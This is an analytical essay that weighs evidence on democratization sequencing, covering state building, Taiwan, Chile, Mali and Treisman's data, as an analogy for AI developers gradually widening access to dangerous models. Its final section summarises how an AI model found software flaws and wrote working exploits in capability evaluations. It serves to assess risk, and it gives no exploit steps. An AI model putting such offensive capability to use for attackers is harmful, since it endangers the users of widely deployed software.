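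Bogaards (2023), in *Refreshing Our Memory of a Classic*, concludes that findings about democratization and war depend heavily on the choice of measure. He also reviews some newer evidence, which is mixed. Denison and Wiegand found in 2021 that incomplete democratization had no significant link to the use of military means in territorial disputes. But Babayev and Mahmudov argue that Armenia's new democratic government turned to nationalism in its struggle with the old elite, and that this provoked Azerbaijan's attack in 2020.

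The Armenian case fits the theory even though Armenia was attacked, because Mansfield and Snyder argue that a nationalist government can frighten its neighbours into striking first. They also accept that a democratizing state may start a war for reasons unrelated to their theory. Both points are sensible, but they mean that counting who attacked whom can't alone confirm or refute the theory.

All of this concerns foreign wars. Mansfield and Snyder think the same forces produce civil wars, but Bogaards notes that, apart from one book chapter, they never tested this systematically. Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder came closer to testing it in *Time to Kill* (2013), which covers elections held after civil wars that have ended since 1945. They found that early elections generally make renewed fighting more likely. The risk is smaller after a decisive victory, or where the armies have demobilized,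 peacekeepers are present, the parties share power, or political, administrative and judicial institutions are strong.

Selection bias is a concern here too, because the places that hurry to hold elections may already have the most fragile peace. Still, the finding is fairly good evidence for delaying elections briefly after a civil war. It is much weaker evidence for a long delay, because peacekeepers can arrive and soldiers can disarm long before a country has a first-rate civil service.

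### Economic growth

In a second version of the argument, early democracy makes countries poorer. Politicians in a weak state can hand out jobs and money to their supporters, and no competent civil service stops them. Francis Fukuyama calls the better route, building a competent state before democracy, the road to Denmark.

*One Road to Riches?* (Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with data on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019, using three statistical methods that handle selection somewhat differently.

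1. Panel regressions follow many countries over time. Gjerløw and colleagues let the estimated effect of democracy on growth vary with the strength of the state. If the state has to come first, democracy should do noticeably worse for growth in weak states than in strong ones.
2. Matching compares only countries that already resemble one another. An earlier version of the study, Gjerlow, Knutsen and colleagues' *Stairways to Denmark*, used coarsened exact matching, which sorts cases into broad bands on their background characteristics and makes comparisons within each band.
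3. Sequence analysis treats a country's whole institutional history as a path. The researchers sorted these paths into "state first", "democracy first" and other types, and checked whether the type of path predicted growth.

They also studied Denmark and Greece, which built their institutions in different orders, partly using a synthetic control. This is an artificial comparison country made from a weighted mix of real ones. The mix should closely follow the country being studied before the change, so that a later gap between them can be used to estimate the change's effect.

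Matching is probably the most useful of these methods because it requires researchers to specify what they are comparing. They can compare a country that democratized under a weak state with one that democratized under a strong state. But a government with a weak state cannot build a strong one right away. Its immediate choice is whether to hold elections or remain an autocracy, so the relevant comparison is with autocracies whose states are also weak. Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues report making both comparisons in *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*.

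None of the three methods gave real support to building the state first. If anything, democratization seemed to help growth, even in weak states. Gjerløw and colleagues suggest that voters can remove a ruler with ruinous policies when the bureaucracy is too weak to restrain him. If so, democracy may be most valuable where the state is weakest. Like Carothers, they doubt that autocrats often build good states, and they think the few who do, as in China, are very reluctant to give up power.

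This is good evidence against the claim that early democracy has a large economic cost. It is weaker evidence that the order makes no difference, because growth figures for the nineteenth century, and for many poor countries today, are so rough that they could easily hide a modest effect. Gjerløw and colleagues also say that their findings concern only growth, and that building the state first might still help a country avoid civil war or keep its democracy.

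### The survival of democracy

The evidence favors sequencing more when the outcome is democracy itself. Andersen and Doucette's *State First?* separates two things that people often combine when they speak of a strong state. State capacity is a state's ability to control its territory and carry out its decisions. Bureaucratic quality is how rigorously and impartially its officials apply the law. A government can have one without the other, for example if its police reach every village but work for the ruling party.

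A state that controls its territory could protect a democracy by policing violent extremists and stopping separatists from building strongholds. Impartial officials could protect it by making it less dangerous to lose an election, because the winners cannot easily use the administration against the losers. Politicians then have less reason to fight over control of the state or to fear giving new groups the vote.

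Andersen and Doucette tested eight versions of the claim that the state must come first. The number comes from three choices with two options each:

- the part of the state that matters, which may be state capacity or bureaucratic quality
- the benefit, which may be that democracy survives or that it deepens, with freer and fairer elections
- the timing, which may concern the state's condition at the first transition or changes in it afterwards

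The data cover up to 119 countries from 1789 to 2015. To count as a democracy, a country needed free and fair elections in which at least half of its men could vote. The measure of state capacity was the share of its territory that a state effectively controls, and the measure of bureaucratic quality was a score from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that relies on several thousand country experts.

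#### Reading one of the regressions

Andersen and Doucette's fullest test of the starting conditions covers 104 countries and 4,510 country-years. Each observation is one democracy in one year. The outcome is 1 if the democracy broke down that year and 0 if it survived. In simplified form, the regression fits this equation:

chance of breakdown = constant + (a × state capacity) + (b × bureaucratic quality) + adjustments

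The two scores run from 0 to 1 and describe the country in the year of its first democratic transition. The regression adjusts for region, calendar year, colonial history, income per person and dependence on oil, and finds the values of a and b that best fit the data. A negative value means a higher score goes with fewer breakdowns.

| Score at the first transition | Effect on the yearly risk of breakdown | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
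|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality (b) | −5.9 points | 1.6 | −9.1 to −2.7 |
| State capacity (a) | −2.9 points | 3.2 | −9.3 to +3.5 |

A country with the best possible bureaucracy has a yearly risk of breakdown 5.9 percentage points lower than an otherwise similar country with the worst. Most real differences in bureaucratic quality are smaller. A gap of half the scale corresponds to about 3 points, but even that compounds over time. If one democracy has a 4% chance of breaking down each year and another has a 1% chance, the first has about a 44% chance of surviving twenty years and the second about 82%.

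The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is, and each range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The whole range for bureaucratic quality lies below zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that result. The range for state capacity includes zero, so the data are consistent with a useful effect, no effect or a slightly harmful one.

This regression alone doesn't show that control of territory is unimportant. The two ranges overlap a good deal, and the one for state capacity includes effects as large as any in the range for bureaucratic quality. Before Andersen and Doucette adjusted for income and oil, state capacity had a clear protective effect of 7.9 points. Controlling its territory may make a state richer, in which case adjusting for income removes part of the effect they want to measure. Andersen and Doucette recognize this problem and use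 these adjustments only as a check on simpler models.

The contrast is much sharper in their tests of what happened after the transition. These compare each country with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as geography. In the fullest version, moving from the bottom to the top of the bureaucratic quality scale lowered the yearly risk of breakdown by 18.2 points (standard error 5.2). The same move on the state capacity scale raised it by 0.2 points (standard error 3.6). Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a gap of that size.

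The results for the deepening of democracy are similar but weaker. Bureaucratic quality at the transition predicted later improvement, but state capacity did not once the model included both. Andersen and Doucette's estimates for changes after the transition were fairly close, at 0.154 for bureaucratic quality and 0.119 for state capacity, although only the first was statistically significant. State capacity also didn't consistently strengthen the effect of bureaucratic quality, so impartial officials seemed able to help even before the state fully controlled its territory.

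#### Could democracy be improving the bureaucracy?

Measuring the bureaucracy at a country's first transition rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, since decades of later democracy cannot have produced officials who were already there. Reverse causation is harder to rule out in the tests of later changes. Andersen and Doucette measured the state a year before the outcome, but a failing democracy might corrupt its officials before it collapses.

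They therefore also used instruments, which are outside factors that should affect the outcome only through the institution under study. They used terrain for state capacity and preindustrial land inheritance rules for bureaucratic quality. The results were similar. But nobody can fully test whether an instrument affects the outcome only through the institution. Inheritance rules, for example, affect how unequal landholding becomes, and that inequality could influence democracy without involving the bureaucracy.

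Some unmeasured cause, such as a habit of trusting strangers, might also produce both impartial officials and stable democracy. And experts may rate a country's past officials more favorably if they know its democracy survived. This could inflate the result for bureaucratic quality more than the result for territory, because territory is less open to interpretation.

The sample is also limited to countries that became democracies at some point. A state that has lost half its territory to militias may never hold a proper election, and so never enter the data. The finding is therefore compatible with Thomas Carothers's view that a country needs a minimal state before it can democratize. It suggests only that, among countries that became democracies, further control of territory did little to protect democracy.

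#### Coups and elected leaders

Researchers have more recently studied what impartial officials protect a democracy from. In *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, Kelemen and Knutsen (2026) summarize a 2025 study by Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning that separates two ways a democracy can end. In one, people outside the government overthrow it, usually in a military coup. In the other, an elected president or prime minister gradually weakens the courts, the opposition and the electoral system while keeping the appearance of democracy. Most breakdowns in recent years have been of the second kind.

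The study used a broader measure of administration, covering hiring on merit, impartiality, corruption and predictable enforcement of the law. Good administration by this measure made a takeover by an elected leader less likely but did not protect against coups. Coercive capacity, measured by control of territory and soldiers per person, did not protect democracy against either.

The result on elected leaders makes sense, because a president who wants to harass the opposition needs tax inspectors, prosecutors and election officials to cooperate. Officials hired on merit, who expect to keep their jobs under the next government, have more reason to refuse. An army offers little protection against a president who commands it. The finding on coups is more surprising, but a strong army also gives potential plotters more force to use, which could cancel out the protection a state might gain from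 firm control of its territory.

### Which institution would have to come first

If any institution has to come first, the best candidate is an administration that applies the rules impartially. Advocates of sequencing usually ask for more than this, a working state and full rule of law, while many governments that say they are preparing for elections build something different. A ruler who spends ten years strengthening the army and extending police control may do almost nothing to make democracy last.

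Even this conclusion doesn't establish that a country should postpone elections. Andersen and Doucette show that democracies do better if they begin with impartial officials, but advocates of sequencing still have to show that countries get such officials by postponing elections. Gjerløw and colleagues are skeptical that they do, and none of the studies of war or survival settles the question.

Andersen and Doucette's results on later changes also weaken the case for a strict order. Democracies became safer when their bureaucracies improved after the transition, so a country can recover from a bad start. Beginning with impartial officials would be better, but a country without them can hold elections and work on the civil service at the same time. These results fit gradualism at least as well as sequencing.

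For AI, the rough counterpart of territorial control is the ability to keep a model secure and cut off people who misuse it. The counterpart of bureaucratic quality is a body that decides who gets access by published criteria and applies them equally to the developer's partners, critics and competitors. States and AI developers differ too much for the coefficients to apply to AI, and security matters more for a dangerous model than control of remote provinces seems to for an established democracy. But a developer could become very good at security and still have nobody who can decide impartially when, and for whom, to relax the restriction. It could set up such a body while access is still narrow, so that the body gains experience with small decisions before it has to make large ones.

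## When rulers who promised to open up did so

Cross-country statistics do not establish whether rulers who postpone elections later hold ones they can lose. Histories of single countries are more useful because they show what a ruler promised, who could enforce the promise and what the ruler expected to happen afterwards. Taiwan is the strongest case for optimism. Its ruling party announced a period of restricted politics, built a capable state, and eventually held free elections and accepted defeat in one.

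### Taiwan's tutelage

Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Chinese Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang (KMT), thought that people who had lived under emperors would need training before they could govern themselves. He planned three stages. First, an army would unify China under military rule. Then the party would govern during a period of "tutelage" while it taught citizens to govern themselves. Constitutional government would follow.

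An early version of the plan allowed three years for military rule and six for the next stage. Sun's 1924 outline replaced these time limits with conditions. In each county, officials would take a census, survey the land, build roads, organize a police force, and teach residents to elect and dismiss officials and vote on laws. The county would then govern itself. Once more than half of the provinces had reached full local self-government, a national assembly would adopt a constitution. One merit of this plan was that a county that was ready didn't have to wait for the others, but the party that ruled in the meantime also judged which counties were ready.

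Sun died in 1925. His successor, Chiang Kai-shek, controlled most of China by 1928. In 1929 the KMT adopted a program of tutelage and promised to complete it in six years. The provisional constitution of 1931 was to stay in force until the government had pacified the country. Civil war and the Japanese invasion then gave the party reasons for delay, some of them good, and a permanent constitution took effect only in December 1947.

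Less than five months later, the "Temporary Provisions" against the communist rebellion overrode parts of the constitution. They gave the president emergency powers, let the president declare when the emergency was over, and lasted until 1991. After losing the mainland in 1949, the KMT ruled Taiwan under martial law for 38 years. A 1960 amendment to the Temporary Provisions exempted Chiang from the limit of two presidential terms, and he died in office in 1975. Legislators elected on the mainland in the late 1940s kept their seats for more than forty years because the government held that their constituents could not vote under communist rule.

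The case for Taiwan as a success has to account for the repression that took place before its rulers opened up. In that repression, which Taiwanese call the White Terror, the government executed at least 3,000 to 4,000 people and imprisoned at least 140,000.

The opening took about ten years. In September 1986 opposition politicians illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, chose not to arrest them. He lifted martial law in July 1987 and died six months later. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, ended the Temporary Provisions on 1 May 1991. In March 1996 voters elected the president directly for the first time, and Lee won with 54%. Four years later the KMT lost the presidency to the DPP and handed it over. The first direct presidential election came 67 years after the KMT promised, in 1929, to finish its preparations in six years.

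Taiwan also waited less than this history suggests. The KMT held local elections from 1950, and independent candidates sometimes won. By 1986 the opposition had politicians with long campaign experience, and the KMT had decades of practice at winning votes. Taiwan therefore supports gradualism about as well as it supports sequencing.

### Why the Kuomintang gave way

Several of Asia's strongest ruling parties have opened up by choice, and Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, try to explain why. They begin with a difference between parties and armies. Soldiers who hand the government to civilians lose it, but a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. *The Strength to Concede* (2013), their later article, adds that such a party exists to keep ruling, and it need not remain authoritarian to do that. In their account, three things have to come together:

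1. The party is strong enough to expect victory in a fair election, usually because it has a capable state behind it and decades of economic growth to its credit.
2. It receives a clear warning that its power has peaked. The warning could be a bad election result, an economic crisis, protests that deny its right to rule, or a foreign patron's threat to withdraw support.
3. Its leader decides that reform is a better way of keeping power than repression.

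A ruling party at the height of its power has no reason to risk opening up, but if it waits until its popularity collapses, it can expect to lose the election and perhaps face retribution, so its leaders may prefer to fight. Slater and Wong call the period in between the "bittersweet spot".

This account fits Taiwan fairly well. The KMT could point to rapid growth, it had a strong organization in every district, and most voters were moderate. But it had also been strong in the 1960s and 1970s without opening up, so its strength can't explain why it opened up when it did.

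Pressure explains the timing better. Slater and Wong note that the KMT's dominance had begun to wane in the early 1980s, even in elections heavily rigged in its favor. The United States had switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979, which left Taiwan dependent on goodwill in Congress. That goodwill suffered in 1984, when gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence murdered a critic of the Chiang family in California. A review of Slater and Wong's book in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, adds that civic groups were calling for reform and Taiwanese nationalists were gaining support. The review also mentions the end of the Cold War, but that could have influenced only the later steps, since Chiang lifted martial law two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

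The KMT answered this pressure with elections rather than mass arrests, probably because it was confident. It's hard to see why a party that had found reasons to wait since 1929 would have stopped waiting in 1986 without that pressure.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea fits Slater and Wong's argument less easily, although they count it as a success. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who seized power in a coup, had promised to leave the presidency after one seven-year term. In April 1987 he broke off talks about letting voters choose his successor directly, and huge protests followed in June. On 29 June Roh Tae-woo, Chun's chosen successor, accepted direct elections. Roh won that December with less than 37% of the vote, because the two main opposition leaders ran against each other.

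The ruling party kept the presidency, so conceding worked. Denney (2013), in *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia*, accepts that, ironically, authoritarian politics was largely responsible for bringing in democracy. But Slater and Wong expect concessions mainly from parties that can count on a very large majority, and Roh could not.

*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020), which examines every democratization since 1800, classes South Korea differently, as a probable case of an elite that made concessions to prevent a revolution. The protests make this reading at least as plausible. Seoul was also due to host the Olympics in 1988, so a massacre would have been unusually damaging. The ruling party was strong enough to survive an opening, but it seems to have opened because refusing had become dangerous.

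South Korea also gives other rulers a reason to be cautious about conceding. In 1996 a court convicted both Chun and Roh over the coup and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. The government pardoned them the next year, but other rulers could reasonably give more weight to the trial.

Singapore tests the theory in a country whose rulers have not opened up. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959. Officials count the votes honestly, but the government restricts protest and the press and controls how electoral districts are drawn. In 2011 the party had its worst result since independence, but still won about 60% of the vote and 81 of the 87 elected seats. Slater and Wong wrote the following year that the PAP was in the ideal position to concede and thrive.

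Singapore's People's Action Party has not opened up. It recovered from its 2011 electoral setback without giving up its advantages, and in 2025 it won about 66% of the vote. Slater and Wong had allowed for this outcome by asking whether the setback would be a strong enough signal to prompt an opening. They also call their argument probabilistic, and their 2022 book, *From Development to Democracy*, treats authoritarian strength as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of opening.

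With these qualifications, the theory can explain either outcome. If a strong party concedes, it read the signal correctly, and if it doesn't, the signal was too weak or the leader misread it. Slater and Wong give the second kind of explanation for Malaysia, where they think the ruling party missed the right moment in 1998, partly because the financial crisis was an ambiguous signal. The theory is therefore of limited help in judging in advance whether a ruler will open up.

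Singapore is also a difficult case for advocates of sequencing. For decades it has had a competent civil service and reliable commercial courts, which are much of what they want in place before a country opens up. The government has stayed popular partly because it governs well, so good preparation may have weakened the pressure to open up.

### Chile's deadline

Unlike Taiwan and Singapore, Chile had a date by which its ruler had to face the voters on equal terms. General Augusto Pinochet, who took power in a coup in 1973, introduced a constitution in 1980 that gave him an eight-year term beginning in March 1981. Before it ended, the commanders of the armed forces and the police had to propose a single candidate for the next eight years, and voters would say yes or no. If they said no, Pinochet would stay for one more year and the country would then hold competitive elections, without anyone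 having to certify that it was ready.

The commanders chose Pinochet as the candidate and set the vote for 5 October 1988. He had little intention of leaving office and was certain of winning a "yes", which would have kept him there until 1997. According to Treisman, the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine dictator disgraced by a fraudulent election in 1986, had shaken Pinochet's team, and they decided their best defense was to make fraud impossible. The constitutional court had already ruled in 1985 that an independent electoral court must be in place before the vote. Opposition parties registered voters and ran their own count.

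About 56% voted no. Treisman reports that Pinochet was furious and, according to later accounts by other junta members, demanded a state of emergency. They blamed him for the crisis and refused. In December 1989 Chileans elected a new president, who took office the following March.

The deadline forced a vote that Pinochet might otherwise have postponed indefinitely. But it would not have removed him without the other commanders, who had their own forces and little wish to break the constitution for him. They also had less to fear from defeat than he did, and the constitution protected the armed forces whoever won. Pinochet gave up the presidency on schedule but kept a good deal of power. After the vote, he negotiated further protections for the military, and he remained commander of the army until 1998.

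### How often rulers meant to open up

Pinochet's opening was a blunder, and Treisman argues that this is the usual pattern. He began with 316 episodes that qualify as democratization under at least one of eight definitions, and removed 46 that did not match any real reform. For the remaining 270 he wrote a history of what happened, drawing on more than 2,000 sources, and judged how the ruler had contributed. He sorted the cases into three groups:

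- Deliberate democratization: the ruler was still in office when the reforms began and had probably made no significant mistake. This covers 23% of cases, averaged over the eight definitions.
- Unintended but unavoidable democratization: the ruler fell before the reforms, without having made a clear mistake. This covers 3%. In Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's shorter account, an example is the Ecuadorian president whom protests forced out during the Great Depression.
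- Democratization by mistake: at least one error by the ruler or the ruling group probably helped to bring it about. This covers 74%.

The share of democratizations that involved mistakes ranges from 67% to 85%, depending on the definition, and it rose from 59% before 1927 to 79% after 1962. These are some of the most common kinds of mistake, along with two rarer ones that matter for gradual openings. A single democratization can involve several kinds.

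| Mistake | Average share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay promoted a son whom fellow officers distrusted |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Pinochet in 1988 |
| Repression that provoked more opposition | 22% | The shooting of students in Bangladesh in 1990 |
| A failed foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 |
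| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union |
| Choosing a leader who turned out to be a reformer | 8% | Francisco Franco of Spain chose Juan Carlos as his successor |

Treisman defines a mistake as any choice that gave the regime worse odds of survival than another feasible choice, even if the ruler could not have known this. This definition is broad, because a dictator makes many decisions and a historian who knows that the regime fell can usually find one that looks bad. A single probable mistake also moves a case out of the deliberate group, even if the ruler's successor then chose reform freely, as happened in Spain.

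Treisman recorded the evidence as unclear when he was unsure. Half of the cases involved two or more mistakes, so many would stay in the mistake group even if a critic rejected one. Leaving out mistakes made more than three years before the change lowered the group's share only from 74% to 71%. A second coder who read the same sources for 14 cases also put 12 of them in the mistake group. This shows that two people can apply the definition consistently, but it doesn't rule out hindsight bias, which would affect both of them.

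Whether Taiwan's ruling party, the KMT, chose to open up depends on whether its leaders' choices count as the party's. Slater and Wong treat the opening as a calculated concession by those leaders. Treisman includes Lee Teng-hui among the reformers whose own side came to see them as traitors, and notes that angry party veterans expelled Lee after his term. Treisman says much the same of B. J. Habibie in Indonesia, another of Slater and Wong's main examples. Both accounts can be right about Taiwan, because Chiang Ching-kuo began the opening deliberately and Lee took it further than many in the party wanted.

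Treisman's finding that 23% of openings were deliberate does not show how often rulers keep promises to open up, because he studies only countries where an opening happened, and most dictators in his sample had promised nothing. Suppose 100 rulers promise free elections, 10 deliberately hold them, and 33 fall after blunders that lead to democracy. Then 10 of the 43 openings, or 23%, are deliberate, but only 10% of the rulers kept their word. If 500 rulers had made the promise and the openings were the same, 23% of the openings would still be deliberate, but only 2% of the rulers would have kept their word.

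In Treisman's figures, most openings began when a ruler lost control, so a plan that depends on the ruler choosing to open up relies on the less common route. Thomas Carothers's doubts about autocrats' motives fit this pattern.

### Elections after coups, and Mali

Military juntas resemble a restrict-first strategy more closely than most dictatorships do, because their leaders often announce at the start that they will hold power only temporarily. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rule, but that most after that were followed by competitive elections. An earlier draft, *Electoral Reversals*, puts the later figure at 74%.

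Marinov and Goemans attribute the rise in elections after coups since 1991 to outside pressure. During the Cold War, a coup leader who sided with one superpower could usually keep its support. Afterwards, Western governments were freer to make aid depend on elections, and the countries most dependent on that aid were the first to hold them. This pattern could partly reflect other differences between countries that receive a lot of aid and countries that don't, but the change over time fits the explanation well.

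An election also doesn't fully show whether a junta gave up power. A 2016 essay on Oxford University Press's blog objected that such findings oversell the link between coups and democracy. A coup leader can hold the promised election and win it, as Brice Oligui Nguema did in Gabon in 2025 with more than 90% of the vote.

Mali is a good test of the argument because its soldiers have made the same promise several times. In 1991 Amadou Toumani Touré, an army officer, overthrew the dictator Moussa Traoré and handed power to an elected president the following year. Soldiers took over again in March 2012. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) found some grounds for optimism in Marinov and Goemans's work because Mali relied on Western aid. The country held a presidential election in 2013.

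The coup of 18 August 2020 has gone differently. According to Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026), the transition was supposed to take 18 months. Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the coup, carried out a second one in May 2021 and became president. When the junta proposed to stay in power for years longer, the regional bloc ECOWAS closed borders and froze Malian assets. It lifted most of these sanctions in July 2022, after the junta published a new timetable that ended in March 2024.

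The junta missed that date too. In September 2023 it postponed the presidential election due in February 2024. Cameroon Tribune's *Mali : la présidentielle reportée* lists the technical reasons the junta gave, including the new constitution, revision of the voter rolls and a dispute with a French company over data. Any of these might justify a delay of some months, but the junta set no new date.

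Mali's junta dissolved all political parties in May 2025. Two months later, its leader, Goïta, enacted a charter that gave him five years as president, renewable until the country achieves "pacification", according to International IDEA's *Mali's new charter allows unlimited terms for junta leader* (2025). The charter also allows him to run in any future election. AFP's *Mali junta chief approves law giving him unlimited mandate* (2025) notes that he can renew the term without a vote.

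Mali's situation had not improved by late 2026. Journal du Mali's *Constitution : 3 ans après, le retour aux urnes en question* (2026) reports that the African Union called for a return to constitutional order in July, but in August there was still no timetable for one. Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026) shows that Goïta still held the title of president of the transition when he met his military chiefs on 24 November.

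China's 1931 constitution had a condition very like Mali's "pacification". Such a condition creates a bad incentive, because a junta that fails to defeat its enemies is allowed to stay in power. allAfrica's *Fête de l'indépendance* (2026) reports that jihadists killed more than a hundred soldiers in an attack on one army camp that September. Under Goïta's charter, such a defeat is a reason for him to remain in office.

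The contrast with 2012 supports Marinov and Goemans's explanation. Western aid gave foreign governments influence over the earlier junta, while Goïta replaced French troops with Russian ones and took Mali out of ECOWAS. The comparison is imperfect because the insurgency has also grown and a national vote is harder to organize than it was. But insecurity doesn't explain why the junta abolished the parties.

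In November 2026, on the first anniversary of its coup, Guinea-Bissau's junta followed the same course. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that it extended its promised one-year transition by about two years. allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years* (2026) reports that General Horta Inta-a, the transitional president, blamed insufficient "technical, material and financial conditions". The junta that would lose office also decided whether the conditions were sufficient, though a poor country may well lack the money for an election.

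### What separated kept promises from broken ones

Five cases can't establish a law, and a sixth might upset the pattern. They do differ in ways that make sense of the results.

| Case | What was supposed to end the restriction | Who could put pressure on the ruler | What the ruler could expect after opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The president's decision that the emergency was over | An organized opposition and the United States | Victory in the first elections | Opened, decades late |
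| South Korea | The end of one presidential term | Mass protests and the United States | A winnable race against divided opponents | Opened |
| Chile | A constitutional deadline | The other commanders and the courts | Eight more years in office | Opened after the ruler lost |
| Singapore | Nothing specific | Voters, within limits | Probable victory, but with less control | Not opened |
| Mali since 2020 | A date, later replaced by "pacification" | ECOWAS, until it lifted most of its sanctions | Loss of office, and possibly prosecution | Not opened by late 2026 |

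A date helps only if someone else can hold the ruler to it. Chile and Mali both had a date, and in Chile the commanders could refuse an order on the night of the vote. In Mali, ECOWAS gave up most of its influence by lifting sanctions in exchange for a timetable, some nineteen months before the election was due, so it had much less to threaten the junta with when the junta postponed the vote. It would have done better to lift the sanctions in stages as the junta completed each step.

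The ruler's prospects after opening matter at least as much. *Democratization Through Strength* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) quotes the political scientist Michael Miller, who argues that democratization is most likely when it will shift power least, because the ruler is already weak or expects to stay strong in a democracy. The KMT expected to stay strong, but a colonel who has no party and has jailed his critics has much worse prospects.

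Rulers are more willing to open up if they can keep some of their advantages, but the public then gets less than it expected, as Chileans did while Pinochet still commanded the army. A complete transfer of power is fairer, but rulers have the most reason to prevent it.

A ruler's promise to open up is often kept by a successor. Chiang Kai-shek's party promised constitutional rule in 1929, and his son and Lee Teng-hui delivered it. Other work by Treisman suggests that reformers who come to power in an autocracy tend either to democratize or to lose their position fairly soon, so the autocrats who last are rarely reformers. A long wait under one leader is therefore a bad sign, but a successor may be a reformer. Treisman also finds that economic development tends to lead to democracy only after the incumbent dictator has gone. This partly answers Carothers, because it means rulers can prepare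 their countries for democracy without intending to.

Outsiders also need a way to organize before the opening, since they may have to force it. Taiwan's opposition gained experience in local elections, and Chile's parties survived underground and returned in time to campaign. Dissolving the parties in Mali may therefore do more lasting damage than postponing the election, because it removes the people who could insist on a new date.

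AI developers can keep a promise to widen access more easily than juntas can keep a promise to open up, as long as wider access means more customers. A company can admit millions of users and remain in charge, much as a strong party can hold elections and win them. Publishing the weights or sharing decisions with outsiders gives up more power, so by Miller's reasoning a developer would probably be slower to do either. Slater and Wong's argument suggests that a developer would be most willing when rivals had begun to catch up but it still expected to do well against them. A developer whose lead was growing would be like the KMT in the 1960s, strong and with no particular reason to make concessions.

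A developer's promise to broaden access "when defenses are ready" is like the condition in Sun's plan. If the developer alone decides what counts as ready, it can delay for as long as it likes. A promise to do so "by June, unless an outside body finds a specific danger" is closer to the Chilean rule, because the developer has to persuade that body before it can extend the wait.

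## What early wide access risks, and what restriction costs

Whether a developer keeps its promise to widen access matters much less if it had no good reason to restrict access. The reason given in Premise 1 is that early wide access does serious harm. The evidence from 2026 supports this fairly well for hacking, at least over a period of months. For biological weapons, the case depends more on argument than on measurement. Restriction also has drawbacks, mostly for people who pose no danger.

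### What one user can do

Mansfield and Snyder argue that early elections lead to war when politicians invent a threat, journalists repeat it and a great many voters respond. A single voter who wants to do harm can't do it alone, because he has one ballot among millions and everyone else can outvote him.

A hacker can act without anyone else's agreement, and a single flaw in common software can put millions of systems at risk overnight, as the Log4j flaw did in 2021, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. An attacker used to need rare skill to find and use such a flaw, but capable models are removing that requirement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack program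 the next morning.

Admitting more users raises the chance that at least one will be an attacker. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a developer that admits 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including an attacker, while a developer that admits a million should expect about ten. The million will also include far more defenders, but their numbers alone can't stop an attack. They have to find the same flaw, fix it and get everyone to install the fix before the attack comes.

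Publishing the weights adds to the danger, because the developer can no longer cut off an attacker it notices. Jeremy Howard, who favors openness, writes in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that models are just a bunch of numbers that people can easily copy and give to their friends for free. If researchers discover a dangerous use a year after publication, the developer can correct its own copy but not the copies other people hold.

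### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for the people who defend the world's most important software.

Anthropic's testers had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits (working programs that take advantage of flaws) for them when a user asked. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The testers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

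Testers put a program on a computer isolated from the internet, asked the model to find a security flaw and let it work. Unknown flaws make a good test because the model can't have memorized them from its training data. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are of a type that other software can confirm automatically, which makes false alarms unlikely. Judging how serious a flaw is takes more expertise, so Anthropic hired outside contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%.

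Anthropic was more worried about exploits than about the flaws themselves. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn a flaw into a usable part of an attack and combine several parts into a complete one. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers who pursue the same improvements will probably get it too.

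These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the model, ran the tests itself and could publish few details while most of the flaws remained unfixed. It did publish digital fingerprints of documents describing some of the flaws, so readers can later confirm that it had those findings in April, though the fingerprints can't show whether it exaggerated them.

### What outsiders found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. It failed a second simulation,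 which involved industrial equipment, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

University researchers developed two harder tests of exploit writing that spring, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and the ExploitBench team checked the results.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
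|---|---|---|
| Exploits for Firefox flaws, over several hundred attempts | 181 working exploits | 2 from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model |
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome | Ran its own code using 21 of them | None from any other model in the same setup |
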